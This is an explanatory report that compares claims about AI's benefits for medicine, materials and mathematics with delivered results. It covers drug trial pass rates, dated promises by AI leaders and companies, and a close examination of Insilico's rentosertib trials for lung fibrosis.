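# AI-for-science benefit claims and delivered results: medicine, materials and mathematics

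## What counts as a delivered benefit

Companies that build artificial intelligence, and many of their investors, argue that it will cure diseases, yield new materials and solve open problems in mathematics. Supporters of rapid development also use this argument against proposals for a pause, meaning a deliberate halt or slowdown in developing more capable AI models. They say the delay would harm patients. AI advocates made that case in September 2026, during a burst of public debate about safety. In *AI is not yet driving drug development*, Primack and Rychlewski (2026) contrast that case with *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), a peer-reviewed article by Andreas Bender and colleagues, which calls the clinical impact of AI so far "disappointingly limited".

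How much AI has already done for science depends on what one counts. A benefit claim is a statement that AI has produced, or will produce, a specific gain for science or people. A delivered result is an outcome that has passed the standard check of its field, such as a completed trial, a synthesised material or a verified proof. Several stages of work separate a claim from a delivered result, and most candidates do not complete them.

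### Medicine

Drug development usually starts with a target, a molecule in the body, most often a protein, whose activity contributes to a disease. Researchers then look for another molecule that acts on it. Shaywitz and Bender (2026) note in *AI in Drug R&D* that public databases hold more than a million known bioactive ligands (molecules that bind to a target and have some biological effect), while marketed drugs number only in the thousands. Besides acting on its target, a drug must reach the right tissue in a sufficient dose, leave other targets mostly alone, and be safe and effective in people.

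AI has made its clearest difference in the early stage of drug development. According to Santoro (2026), who writes on the pharmaceutical industry, Insilico Medicine reports that it took about 18 months and roughly $2.6 million to get from choosing a target to having a candidate ready for first safety tests. The same work traditionally took four to six years.

Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of animal-to-human translation*, followed treatments, including some that were not drugs, from their first animal study onwards. Among 281 treatments with at least ten years of history, 50% reached some human study, 40% reached a randomised trial (one in which chance decides who gets the treatment) and 5% reached approval. Treatments that reached these stages took a median of five, seven and ten years from the first animal study. Positive results in animals and in people agreed fairly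 well (86% concordance), so a promising animal result often holds up in an early human study even though the treatment never reaches the market. The sample leans towards neurological disease, and the approval share varied by field, from none of the 16 mental health treatments to 20% of a small group of cancer treatments.

Human trials then run in three phases. Phase I tests safety and dose in a small group, often of healthy volunteers. Phase II gives the drug to patients with the disease and looks for a first sign of effect, but is too small to settle whether the drug works. Phase III is a larger trial meant to confirm that it does. The participant numbers, study lengths and first set of pass rates below come from *Step 3*, a public guide from the US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The second set comes from Chancellor (2024). *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates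 Falling?* analysed 10,954 programmes for the data firm Citeline, each pairing one drug with one disease.

| Stage | Participants | Length of a study | Share moving on, FDA guide | Share moving on, industry data 2014–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 20–100 | Several months | About 70% | 47.3% |
| Phase II | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% | 28.0% |
| Phase III | 300–3,000 | 1–4 years | 25–30% | 55.0% |
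| Application for approval | – | – | – | 91.8% |

The two sets of rates differ on where drugs fail, most of all in Phase III, but they imply almost the same odds overall. Chancellor's four rates multiply to 6.7%, and the FDA's three to between 5.8% and 6.9%. Part of the difference reflects changing practice. Companies increasingly enrol patients in Phase I and look for early signs of effect, to stop weak drugs before the expensive trials. Chancellor found that Phase I success fell from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40% in 2021–23. A claim that AI-discovered drugs beat the Phase I average therefore means little unless we know which average it uses and which years that average covers.

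The whole clinical stage took a median of 10 years in 2025, according to IQVIA (2026), a company that runs trials for drug makers. The longest study lengths in the table add up to less than seven years. IQVIA attributes the long clinical stage to slow enrolment, long trials and gaps between trials. Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026) gives 9.7 years for 2023 and 8.9 for 2024, so the time has not fallen steadily. Costs also rise with each phase. Santoro puts the average study at about $4 million in Phase I, $13 million in Phase II and $20 million, often far more, in Phase III.

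An approved drug has not necessarily helped patients. Regulators often accept a proxy that doctors can observe earlier than the outcome that matters, such as a shrinking tumour instead of longer life. *An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals* (Elbaz, Haslam and Prasad, 2024) examined 392 US approvals of cancer drugs between 2006 and 2023. Of these, 87 (22%) were based on evidence that patients lived longer. For another 38 (10%), later tests showed a survival gain, and for 130 (33%) nobody had yet tested survival.

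Some cancer drugs reach the market through accelerated approval, under which the FDA accepts a proxy measure and asks for a confirmatory trial afterwards. Of 102 such trials in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, 34 found a significant effect on survival. Of the 35 that reported on quality of life, 14 found a significant effect. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* estimates that 178,700 patients in Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, received cancer drugs earlier because of accelerated approval. About one in six of them took a drug for a use that later lost its approval.

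### Materials

A new material often begins with a researcher or an AI system proposing an arrangement of atoms. A computer then estimates its energy, usually with density functional theory, which approximates the quantum mechanics of electrons. The structure counts as a predicted stable crystal if no combination of other compounds made from the same elements has a lower energy. The standard calculation assumes a perfect crystal at absolute zero and doesn't show how to make the material. Many structures that pass may be impossible to make by any practical route.

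Chemists must then synthesise the material and confirm that they have made the intended compound and not a known one or a mixture. Next they measure the property that motivated the search, such as how well the material conducts electricity or stores charge. To become a product, the material must also survive use, and a factory must be able to make it cheaply and in quantity. Materials science has no equivalent of the FDA to record each candidate's progress, so it has no pass rates like those for drugs. Individual histories give some idea of how long the process takes. John Goodenough's group at Oxford reported lithium cobalt oxide as a battery electrode in 1980, and Sony sold the first commercial lithium-ion battery in 1991. High-temperature superconductors, first found in 1986, still have mainly specialised uses.

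### Mathematics

The path in mathematics is short. Someone proposes a proof, others check it, and mathematicians may then use it. Checking by human readers can take years. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, a reviewer found a gap, and a corrected version appeared in print only in 1995. A formal proof shifts most of the checking to a computer. Its author writes every step in a language such as Lean, and the computer accepts or rejects each one. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem mathematicians had in mind.

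A proof is a delivered result once it has been checked, with no ten-year wait. Mathematicians benefit as soon as a hard problem is solved, since they seek understanding, but benefits to everyone else depend on later uses that are very hard to forecast. For example, Leonhard Euler published a theorem about remainders in 1763, and its best-known application, RSA encryption, came in 1977.

### "Discovered"

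News reports and company statements use the word "discovered" for nearly every stage described above. In materials science, it can mean that a calculation gave a favorable result. In mathematics, they may use "solved" when an AI system has proposed a proof that nobody has yet checked or found an old solution that specialists had overlooked.

Usage is most confusing in medicine, because AI can contribute at several stages. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, sorted the programmes that IQVIA had verified as AI-enabled. In the largest share, AI designed a molecule, typically against a target that biologists already knew. In a smaller share, AI helped to identify the target. A handful did both, and in others AI only helped to choose which disease or which patients to treat. All of these can be labelled "AI-discovered drugs", although finding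 a new cause of disease is a far bigger contribution than finding another molecule for a known cause.

AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* notes that there is no agreed threshold for calling a drug AI-discovered. As of autumn 2026, no drug widely accepted as AI-discovered had full US approval. The closest to approval was zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that the company Nimbus found by using physics-based simulation and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds. Peter Tummino, who leads research at Nimbus, rejects the phrase "first AI-approved drug" for it.

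### What a check needs

Checking a benefit claim requires a deadline, a measure that supporters and skeptics would both accept in advance, the outcome on that measure, and an estimate of what the outcome would have been without AI. Without a deadline, a claim can never be shown to have failed. The difference between the actual outcome and the estimated outcome without AI is the counterfactual gain, which is the hardest part to establish.

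The claim that AI will shorten drug development is common but usually comes without a date. The length of clinical development is a reasonable measure, but the 10-year median for 2025 is weak evidence either way, because a drug that finished a ten-year programme that year entered human trials around 2015, before most of today's AI existed. Insilico's 18 months are better evidence of speed. But if the clinical stage still takes ten years, the saving shortens a path of 14 to 16 years by roughly 18 to 28%, and only for a drug that survives the trials.

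Roland compares AI-enabled programmes at small drug companies with programmes without AI at companies of similar size. Over a recent three-year period, the AI-enabled programmes had a Phase I success rate of 75%, well above the other group's. In Phase II the two groups did about equally well. The comparison is useful, but the AI-enabled group is small and programmes were not randomly assigned to it. If it contains more drugs aimed at familiar targets, whose side effects are better understood, some of the Phase I advantage could come from the choice of target rather than from AI.

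For a single drug, the counterfactual gain from AI is roughly the number of years earlier the drug arrives because of AI, multiplied by the number of patients who take it each year and by how much better each of them does than on the best alternative. If AI brings a drug forward by two years, and the drug gives 50,000 patients a year an extra six months of life each, the gain is 50,000 years of life. Counting everyone who ever takes the drug would greatly overstate the gain, since most of them would have had it anyway.

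The first number can be close to zero. Shaywitz cites an analysis by Daphne Koller, founder of the AI drug company insitro, which found that about a quarter of the drug-target pairs in the 2024 pipeline involved only 37 targets, each with more than 50 drugs in development. Patients would lose little if one drug for such a target were removed. For the industry as a whole, the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) gives a rough baseline. Companies launched 79 drugs with new active substances in 2025, and the institute expects 70 to 80 a year over the next five years, based on the late-stage pipeline and past success rates. A sustained rise well above that range would suggest that something had changed, but crediting AI would take further evidence.

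### Frontier models and specialised models

The comparison also has to specify the kind of AI. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, such as those behind the leading chatbots. A specialised scientific model does one scientific task, and the best-known example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Shaywitz stresses that this task was favourable for AI because decades of laboratory work had supplied reliable answers to learn from, and evolution has conserved protein folding well enough that data from distant species help.

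Proposals for a pause mostly concern frontier models, while many of the best-known scientific successes came from specialised ones. Nimbus identified zasocitinib in 2020, before general-purpose chatbots were in wide use, so the drug is weak evidence that slowing frontier models would delay medicines. But frontier models now write code, read the literature and operate specialised tools, and a stricter pause might restrict both kinds of model. Even so, anyone who cites a specialised success as an argument against pausing frontier models needs to explain how that success depends on them.

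### Why the benefit side matters

The simplest cost-benefit argument compares how much a pause would reduce the assumed probability that advanced AI kills most or all people, multiplied by the size of that loss, with the length of the pause multiplied by the yearly benefit lost. Formal models of when to build advanced AI add discounting, the chance that current people die before the benefits arrive, and other terms, but they still require an estimate of the benefit. That estimate should include only gains that would not happen without the AI models the pause would stop. Including drugs that specialised models would have produced anyway overstates the benefit lost to a pause, and leaving out cures that only stronger models could find understates it.

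The evidence on that figure starts with dated promises from AI leaders and drug companies, because they establish what to check. Results in patients come next, first trial by trial and then as success rates across many drugs, followed by re-checks of claimed materials and by computer-checked proofs. Statistics on science as a whole bear on whether individual successes add up to faster progress. The remaining evidence is more argument than measurement. It covers whether stronger AI would speed up cures, how cost-benefit models handle the gains, and what a pause would delay.

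## What AI leaders and drug companies promised, and by when

The best-known promises about AI and disease come from the chief executives Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Hassabis also runs Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that grew out of DeepMind in 2021 to build on AlphaFold. Smaller companies that use AI to find drugs, such as Exscientia, BenevolentAI, Recursion and Insilico Medicine, have also made claims. The table gives the main promises, any conditions or hedges, and their status on 5 December 2026. Deadlines given as a number of years count from the date of the statement.

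| Speaker and date | Promise | Condition or hedge | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Hopkins (Exscientia), January 2020 | AI creates "all new drugs" | "potentially" | End of the 2020s | Not yet due |
| Amodei, October 2024 | 50–100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5–10 years | Clock starts when "powerful AI" arrives | 2031–2036 if it arrives in 2026 | Conditional |
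| Hassabis, January 2025 | AI-designed drugs in clinical trials | "hopefully" | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Hassabis, April 2025 | The end of disease | "maybe" | About 2035 | Not yet due |
| Hassabis, September 2025 | Drug discovery in months instead of years | "I'd like to see" | About 2027 | Not yet due |
| Altman, September 2025 | AI can "figure out how to cure cancer" | "Maybe", with 10 gigawatts of computing and continued AI progress | None | Conditional, no date |
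| Recursion, September 2025 | Approaches like its own will do best in the long term | None | None | No date |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | Isomorphic's first clinical trials | None reported | End of 2026 | Under four weeks left; none begun by 17 November |
| Amodei, 2026 | Many new treatments that "work really well" | His predictions about AI are correct | "soon" | Conditional, no date |

Isomorphic missed the only deadline in the table that has passed, and no promise has clearly come true on time. One missed deadline is too little evidence to judge how reliable such promises are. Isomorphic's revised date for its first trials is the end of December 2026, and Hassabis's target for faster drug discovery is about 2027. The other promises are due years from now, depend on a condition or have no date.

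### Drugs in trials

Isomorphic's first human trial is the easiest promise to check. On 21 January 2025, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Hassabis said that the company would "hopefully" have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of the year, adding, "That's the plan" (Bloomberg Law, *DeepMind’s Hassabis Sees AI-Designed Drug Trials This Year*, 2025). In July Isomorphic's president, Colin Murdoch, was still describing preparations for human trials (Nolan, *Alphabet’s Isomorphic Labs has grand ambitions to ‘solve all diseases’ with AI*, 2025).

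A year after his first statement, again in Davos, Hassabis moved the date for clinical trials to the end of 2026, which Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026) described as a delay. Fortune (2026) noted that month that competitors such as Insilico already had candidates in trials in China. In May, Quartz (2026) reported that the new target still stood and that Hassabis had told Bloomberg he "misspoke" about the old one and had been referring to pre-clinical trials, meaning laboratory and animal tests. Later that month he declined to offer any timeline, according to Garfinkle's *Demis Hassabis on his rush to ‘solve all disease’* (2026).

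On 17 November 2026 Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion of new investment and said it was driving its first programmes "towards clinical trials". It had not yet moved any candidate into trials (pharmaphorum, *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in massive third round*, 2026). The announcement did not name the first candidate or give a date for the first human dose, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026).

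Isomorphic's schedule appears to have slipped. Hassabis said "clinical trials" in Davos, and six months later Murdoch was speaking of human trials. If Hassabis did mean pre-clinical work, Isomorphic may have met the 2025 date, since it has begun that work. Drug programmes often slip by a year, and the delay is not evidence of whether Isomorphic's molecules will work.

The change in what counts as success matters more. Hassabis told Garfinkle that Isomorphic is building a platform to solve "all disease" and that "We don't measure ourselves by one individual program." He has a point, because most drugs fail and even a good method will produce failures. But the first trial was the only near-term result with a date. The alternative, a success rate across many of the company's drugs, will take a decade or more to measure.

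In February 2026 Isomorphic reported progress at an earlier step. It said its design software correctly predicted how a small molecule sits in a protein in about half of the hardest test cases, compared with about a quarter for AlphaFold 3. This is a proxy measure of drug design, several stages away from a benefit to patients. Despite the delay, the company raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 and $5 billion in November. Its partners Eli Lilly and Novartis were more cautious, paying $45 million and $37.5 million upfront and tying substantial further payments to research milestones.

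In January 2020 Andrew Hopkins, then chief executive of the British company Exscientia, told the BBC that by the end of the decade "all new drugs could potentially be created by AI". Exscientia had just announced that a molecule it designed with AI was ready for human trials after 12 months, instead of the usual five years or so. If Hopkins meant drugs that reach patients by 2030, the promise will almost certainly fail. Nearly all of those drugs must already be in human trials, and *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (Rogelberg, 2025) cites a Boston Consulting Group count of only 75 drugs and vaccines from AI-focused companies that had entered trials. If he meant drugs that chemists start designing in 2030, he could still be right.

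Exscientia merged with the American company Recursion in 2024. In May 2025 Recursion dropped three of its prospective drugs, and by that September none of the compounds it had discovered with AI had reached the market. A spokesperson told Rogelberg that the cuts were "data-driven" and a planned outcome of the merger. The spokesperson also said that the industry's 90% failure rate was unacceptable and that approaches like Recursion's would be best placed for long-term success, but gave no number or date for that success, so nobody can check the claim. Recursion could make a checkable promise, for example that 20% of its drugs entering trials before 2028 will win approval, although the answer would come only in the late 2030s.

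BenevolentAI, another early AI drug company, restructured in December 2024, left the Amsterdam stock exchange in March 2025 and then merged with Osaka Holdings. When a company disappears, nobody remains to answer for its forecasts. The AI drug companies still in the news are there partly because they did well, so their record makes the field's promises look more reliable than they were.

Insilico's best-known claim is that it has already gone from choosing a target to having a drug candidate in 18 months. Of the four companies, it has the strongest case for having delivered on speed, though only for the stage before human trials.

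### Curing disease

In an April 2025 interview with the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, Hassabis said that the end of disease was within reach, "maybe within the next decade or so", which would be about 2035. Taken at face value, the claim would be refuted by a single common disease that was still incurable in 2036, but the "maybe" weakens it to a statement about what is possible.

The length of clinical trials makes the date hard to meet. At the recent median of ten years, a drug that enters its first human trial in early 2027 would finish in 2037. To cure all disease by about 2035, the cures would have to be in trials already, or trials would have to become much shorter. Some trials go faster when a treatment works very well, but nobody has shown this across many diseases.

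Hassabis has also talked about the time needed to find a drug, as distinct from the time needed to test it. In January 2025 he said that Isomorphic was working to cut drug discovery from a decade or more to "weeks or months". In September he told Bloomberg Television that he would like to see discovery take months instead of years "in the next couple of years", according to Bloomberg Law's *DeepMind CEO Sees AI Cutting Drug Discovery From Years to Months* (2025). That puts the deadline around September 2027, and the claim is reasonably checkable if he says where discovery begins and ends. Isomorphic is five years old and has no drug in trials, but it spent much of that time building its software, so its history is a poor test of how fast the finished software works.

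Altman's promise is the least definite of the three. In a September 2025 blog post he wrote that amazing things would be possible if AI stayed on its expected trajectory, and added, "Maybe with 10GW of compute, AI can figure out how to cure cancer." An August 2026 article in the AI publication Transformer quoted the line alongside an estimate that AI data centres worldwide already draw about 30 gigawatts.

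Altman probably meant 10 gigawatts devoted to the problem, while the 30 gigawatts serve every use of AI, so the comparison is less damaging than it looks. But he did not say how long the computers would have to run, which cancers he had in mind, or who would judge whether the AI had succeeded. Transformer notes that cancer is more than 200 diseases. Even if AI did "figure out how" to cure one of them, the result would be a candidate treatment that still had to go through trials.

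### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei made the most detailed promise in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. His central forecast is that AI will let biology and medicine make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century".

The 5 to 10 years start only when "powerful AI" exists. Amodei defines this as a system that is more able than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can do anything a person can do through a computer, including directing laboratory equipment. It works alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and its owners can run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

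He then lists what the compressed century might bring:

- prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases
- the elimination of most cancer, with cases and deaths perhaps 95% lower
- prevention of Alzheimer's disease and cures for most genetic disease
- cures for most mental illness
- a human lifespan twice as long, at about 150 years

Amodei considers what the world would look like if all the advances in physical health on his list arrived 7 to 12 years after he wrote, between late 2031 and late 2036. He calls this timeline aggressive. He also writes that the list is not based on a rigorous method and "will almost certainly prove wrong in the details". His forecast concerns the overall scale of change, so one failed item would not refute it.

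Parts of Amodei's forecast can still be tested. He reasons that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades, so ordinary research is on course to eliminate most cancer this century. A 2% annual fall adds up to 64% after 50 years and 87% after 100, and takes about 148 years to reach 95%. His 95% figure for cancer therefore requires more than a century of progress at the current rate, compressed into a shorter period. At ten times the usual pace, death rates would fall by about 18% a year. If they are still falling by only 2% or 3% a year five years after powerful AI arrives, that would be an early sign that the forecast is wrong.

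Nobody could confirm by 2036 that people will live to 150, even if the necessary drugs existed, because no one would have had time to reach that age. Doctors would have to rely on proxy measures of ageing, and Amodei says reliable ones are perhaps the most important thing still missing.

### Why conditional promises are hard to check

A forecast of the form "if powerful AI arrives, cures will follow within ten years" is false only if powerful AI arrives and the cures do not follow. Drug failures before then cannot refute it, so it has no track record. People can still judge it by the reasoning behind it, as they do with the conditional forecasts that engineers and economists make.

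The forecast is hard to judge partly because its start date is unclear. No one is responsible for announcing that powerful AI exists, and it may arrive gradually. Amodei's examples of what it could do include proving unsolved theorems, which AI now does, but whether AI meets other parts of his definition is arguable. In 2037, a critic could count from 2026 and call the forecast failed, while a supporter could count from 2030 and ask for three or four more years.

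Amodei's forecast of "fifty to 100 years of progress" is also hard to measure, because it refers to what human biologists would have achieved without AI, which nobody will ever observe. He suggests extrapolating from the past, for instance by asking what ten discoveries on the scale of CRISPR, the gene-editing technique, would be worth. He estimates that biology makes about one such discovery a year and that powerful AI could raise the rate at least tenfold. A faster rate would show up years before any cure, so it is a useful early test, though people would disagree about which discoveries to count.

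The thin record of AI-discovered drugs does not refute these forecasts, because the record comes from today's AI and the forecasts are about much stronger systems. The Transformer article has an imagined enthusiast make this objection: "You're talking about today's AI models!" The article's reply addresses a separate question, how much a stronger system would help. It argues that even a superintelligent system could not simulate the course of a disease that nobody has fully recorded in a living body.

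Successes with older AI tools cannot support the forecast if failures with those tools are excluded as evidence against it, but some supporters cite the successes anyway. In August 2026, when Moderna's cancer vaccine was in the news, people in the technology industry called it proof that AI now discovers cancer vaccines. The publication Transformer pointed out that the vaccine's first human trial began in September 2022, before ChatGPT launched, and that the machine learning used to make it is routine in large biomedical projects.

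Missed dates are some evidence of how reliable a forecaster is. Hassabis was wrong about a date less than a year away for a company he runs, so his ten-year forecast for all of medicine should probably have at least as wide a margin of error. But this is one case, and a forecaster can be too optimistic about a schedule and still be right about where a technology is going.

### What the forecasters and others say now

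On 15 August 2026, Amodei wrote on X that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, Anthropic included, is that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world", and added, "That is totally on us." Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduced the passage. Amodei was explaining why the public distrusts the industry. He argued that only "actually curing cancer" would help, and that an advertising campaign about curing cancer would not, because most people would think it deceptive.

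The statement deserves more weight than a promise would, because it runs against Amodei's commercial interest at a time when, as Ma (2026) notes in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, Anthropic and OpenAI are both heading for stock market listings. It does not withdraw his 2024 forecast, and even on his most aggressive timeline the forecast period had barely begun. Amodei said that there were "early glimmers" of remarkable results, and that he would avoid empty promises until there were real accomplishments. But in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, another essay from 2026, he wrote that if he is right about AI there will "soon" be many treatments that work very well, and he wants regulators to prepare for them. He is already using the forecast to argue for policy changes, although nobody can yet check it.

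People who work on AI in biology tend to promise less. Eric Kelsic, who runs the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics, told Transformer that AI will not cure cancer by itself but will "absolutely" be a critical part of how people cure all disease. Jory Bell, who invests in AI-driven biology at the venture firm Playground Global, worries that companies that raise huge sums by promising to cure everything will disappoint the public and damage the field. Both have a financial stake in AI-driven biology, so neither has an obvious reason to understate what AI can do.

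The IQVIA Institute, which has less at stake in AI specifically, forecasts no rise in the yearly number of new drugs over the next five years. Most of the drugs behind that forecast predate today's AI, so it is not evidence against Amodei's claims. But it does suggest that even a very large improvement in drug design would barely raise the number of new medicines before the early 2030s.

Investors were also less certain than the people making the promises. Venture capital deals with AI drug companies peaked at more than 40 in 2021, worth about $1.8 billion. In 2025 there had been fewer than 20 by September, worth about half as much. Scott Schoenhaus, an analyst at KeyBanc Capital Markets, blamed the decline more on high interest rates than on the technology. He also said the next 12 months of data from AI drug companies would be critical in showing how well they were likely to do.

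## Trials in patients

Some of the data Schoenhaus was waiting for has arrived. The Japanese company Takeda has reported Phase III results for the psoriasis pill zasocitinib, and the FDA is reviewing it. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient had taken a dose in its Phase III trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring. Recursion, BenevolentAI and others have stopped programmes that were also labelled as AI, and one company ended a trial after two patients died.

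The strongest evidence comes from randomised trials. These assign patients by chance to the drug or to a comparison, usually a placebo, so the groups should differ only in their treatment and in luck. In a double-blind trial, neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the drug. If the treated group then does better by more than luck would plausibly produce, the drug caused the difference.

A placebo-controlled trial works equally well for any drug, whether it came from an AI system, a chemist's hunch or a soil bacterium. It therefore cannot show that AI made the difference. To measure that, researchers would have to compare drugs made with AI against drugs made without it for the same diseases. A trial can still test an idea that AI contributed. If software proposed that a certain protein drives a disease, and a drug that blocks the protein helps patients, the proposal was probably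 right.

### Rentosertib

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF) gradually stiffens the lungs with scar tissue. It affects more than 3 million people worldwide, and half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis. The FDA approved pirfenidone and nintedanib for it in 2014. Both slow the loss of lung function, but neither restores it.

Insilico used AI both to choose the target and to design the molecule. According to Insilico Medicine (2026), a program called PandaOmics combined molecular measurements from scarred tissue with maps of gene and protein interactions, scientific papers, patents and a score for links to ageing. A protein called TNIK ranked first among the kinases, which are enzymes that switch other proteins on or off. A second program, Chemistry42, then generated molecules to block TNIK. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* reports that researchers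 first worked out the structure of one region of TNIK, and the AI proposed molecules that could bond to that region and fill a deep pocket beside it.

Ren and colleagues (2024), in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, report the 18 months that Insilico cites for this work, along with a Phase I trial in 78 healthy volunteers that raised no major safety concerns. Researchers had long studied TNIK as a cancer target, according to Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF*. The AI's contribution was to connect the protein to lung fibrosis, which nobody had treated by blocking TNIK, and to design a molecule that blocks it.

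The Phase IIa trial, an early and small form of Phase II, enrolled 71 patients at 22 Chinese hospitals. Groups of 17 or 18 patients took a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. The main measure of lung function was forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. On average, it rose by 98.4 mL (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) in patients taking 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 mL (95% confidence interval −116.1 to 75.6) in the placebo group.

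The difference between the groups is about 119 mL, but it is very uncertain. A rough calculation from the two intervals puts it between a loss of 10 mL and a gain of almost 250 mL, so the trial does not rule out that the drug had no effect. The trial was designed mainly to measure safety, not to settle whether the drug works, and side effects were about as common on the drug as on placebo.

The results at the two lower doses were weaker. GEN's *Insilico Plans Pivotal Trial for AI-Based IPF Candidate* reported that patients on 60 mg once a day improved by two points more than the placebo group on a questionnaire about coughing, while patients on the lower doses had no meaningful improvement. One of the lower-dose groups took 30 mg twice a day, the same daily total as the top-dose group. The drug may need to reach a high peak in the blood to work, or, with only 18 patients in each group, the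 top-dose result may be partly due to chance.

#### The changed placebo figure

When Insilico first announced the results in November 2024, it reported a loss of 62.3 mL in the placebo group. The results it published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025 put that loss at 20.3 mL. The top-dose figure was the same both times, so the drug's apparent benefit fell from 161 mL to 119 mL, or by about a quarter.

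One patient probably accounts for the change in the placebo group's average from −20.3 to −62.3 mL. The published analysis includes a version that leaves out two patients, one on placebo and one on the lowest dose, whose two readings before treatment differed by more than 600 mL. If the placebo patient's baseline reading was too low, the patient would seem to have gained a lot of lung capacity during the trial. Removing one patient with an apparent gain of about 650 mL from the group of 17 would lower the average by that much. Nobody was left out of the top-dose group, which would explain why its figure did not change.

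If this is right, the first announcement left out the doubtful patient and the published headline figure includes everyone. Trials usually count everyone, because researchers who choose whom to drop can bias the result. But the smaller placebo loss isn't necessarily closer to the truth. In a much larger IPF trial, described below, patients on placebo lost about 184 mL in a year, or roughly 42 mL in 12 weeks, about halfway between Insilico's two figures. When a single patient can move a group's average by 42 mL, the size of the benefit is close to unknown.

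#### Side effects and a comparison

Liver problems are the main safety concern. Buntz (2025), in *Insilico’s AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results*, reports that seven patients stopped treatment because of liver injury or dysfunction. Four of them were also taking nintedanib, which can itself harm the liver. Only 12 of the 18 patients (67%) on the top dose completed the treatment, compared with 88% of the placebo group. *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, an account from Peking Union Medical College Hospital (PUMCH), which led the trial, reports liver abnormalities and diarrhoea at 14.8% each, which matches eight of the 54 patients who took rentosertib. It also reports that all side effects went away once patients stopped taking the drug.

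Fierce Biotech's *Insilico's AI-designed med tied to respiratory health improvements* covered the 2024 announcement. The announcement gave few safety details, so the liver findings became clear only with the full paper. Those findings matter for the next trial, which lasts more than four times as long. If a third of patients again stop taking the effective dose, researchers will have to estimate the drug's effect when many patients are no longer taking it.

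Small IPF trials can produce encouraging results for drugs with no reported AI contribution. HCPLive's *GRI-0621 Improves FVC, Reduces Fibrotic Biomarkers in IPF* (2026) describes a 12-week trial of a drug that acts on receptors for vitamin A-like compounds. Among 35 patients, the change in lung capacity was 99 mL better on the drug than on placebo. A difference of about 100 mL over 12 weeks, like the one reported for rentosertib, is therefore not evidence of an effect peculiar to AI, though the similarity doesn't show that either result is wrong.

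#### The trials still to report

Insilico also ran a Phase IIa trial in the United States, planned for 60 patients. A second positive result would be valuable because the Chinese trial's published limitations include small groups, short follow-up and a lack of ethnic diversity. The US trial's entry in FDAAA TrialsTracker (*NCT05975983*), a database that checks whether companies publish their results on time, gives a completion date of 28 February 2026 and a legal reporting deadline of 28 February 2027. The entry had no results in March 2026, and when Insilico announced Phase III in July, it based its case on the Chinese trial.

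The Phase III trial is due to enrol 320 patients and compare rentosertib with a placebo over 52 weeks. In 2024 Insilico expected its next step to be a global Phase IIb trial of about 270 patients, starting in the second half of 2025. It skipped that trial and went into Phase III about a year later, with Chinese physicians leading the trial.

Whether 320 patients are enough depends on how well the drug works. The best comparison is nerandomilast, another IPF drug, which the FDA approved in October 2025. AJMC (2025) reports that nerandomilast's trial had 1,177 patients, most of them already on pirfenidone or nintedanib. Patients on the higher dose lost 114.7 mL of lung capacity, against 183.5 mL on placebo. If Insilico's patients vary as much as those did, and half of them receive the drug, its trial should measure the difference to within about 60 mL. It would very probably detect a benefit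 of 119 mL, but would have only about a 60% chance of detecting one the size of nerandomilast's, 68.8 mL. Benefits seen in early trials usually shrink in larger ones, partly because companies continue with the drugs that happened to look best, so a benefit that small is a serious possibility.

Insilico hopes to enrol the last patient in its Phase III trial by November 2028, have first results by December 2029 and win approval by September 2030 (Proffitt 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*). Enrolment alone would take more than two years, about twice as long as each patient's treatment. Insilico picked TNIK as the drug's target at the end of 2019, so going from target to approval would take almost 11 years even if everything goes to plan. AI accelerated the first year and a half. Alex Zhavoronkov, Insilico's chief executive, told reporters that once a company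 has a candidate, "you're moving with the speed of traffic."

#### Biological age

Zhavoronkov ultimately wants to treat ageing itself, and he calls IPF a "gateway" to other diseases. A September 2026 analysis concerned rentosertib and patients' "biological age". Researchers estimate biological age with ageing clocks, models that predict a person's age from molecules in a sample, such as blood proteins. If a clock gives a lower age after treatment, they may describe the patient as biologically younger.

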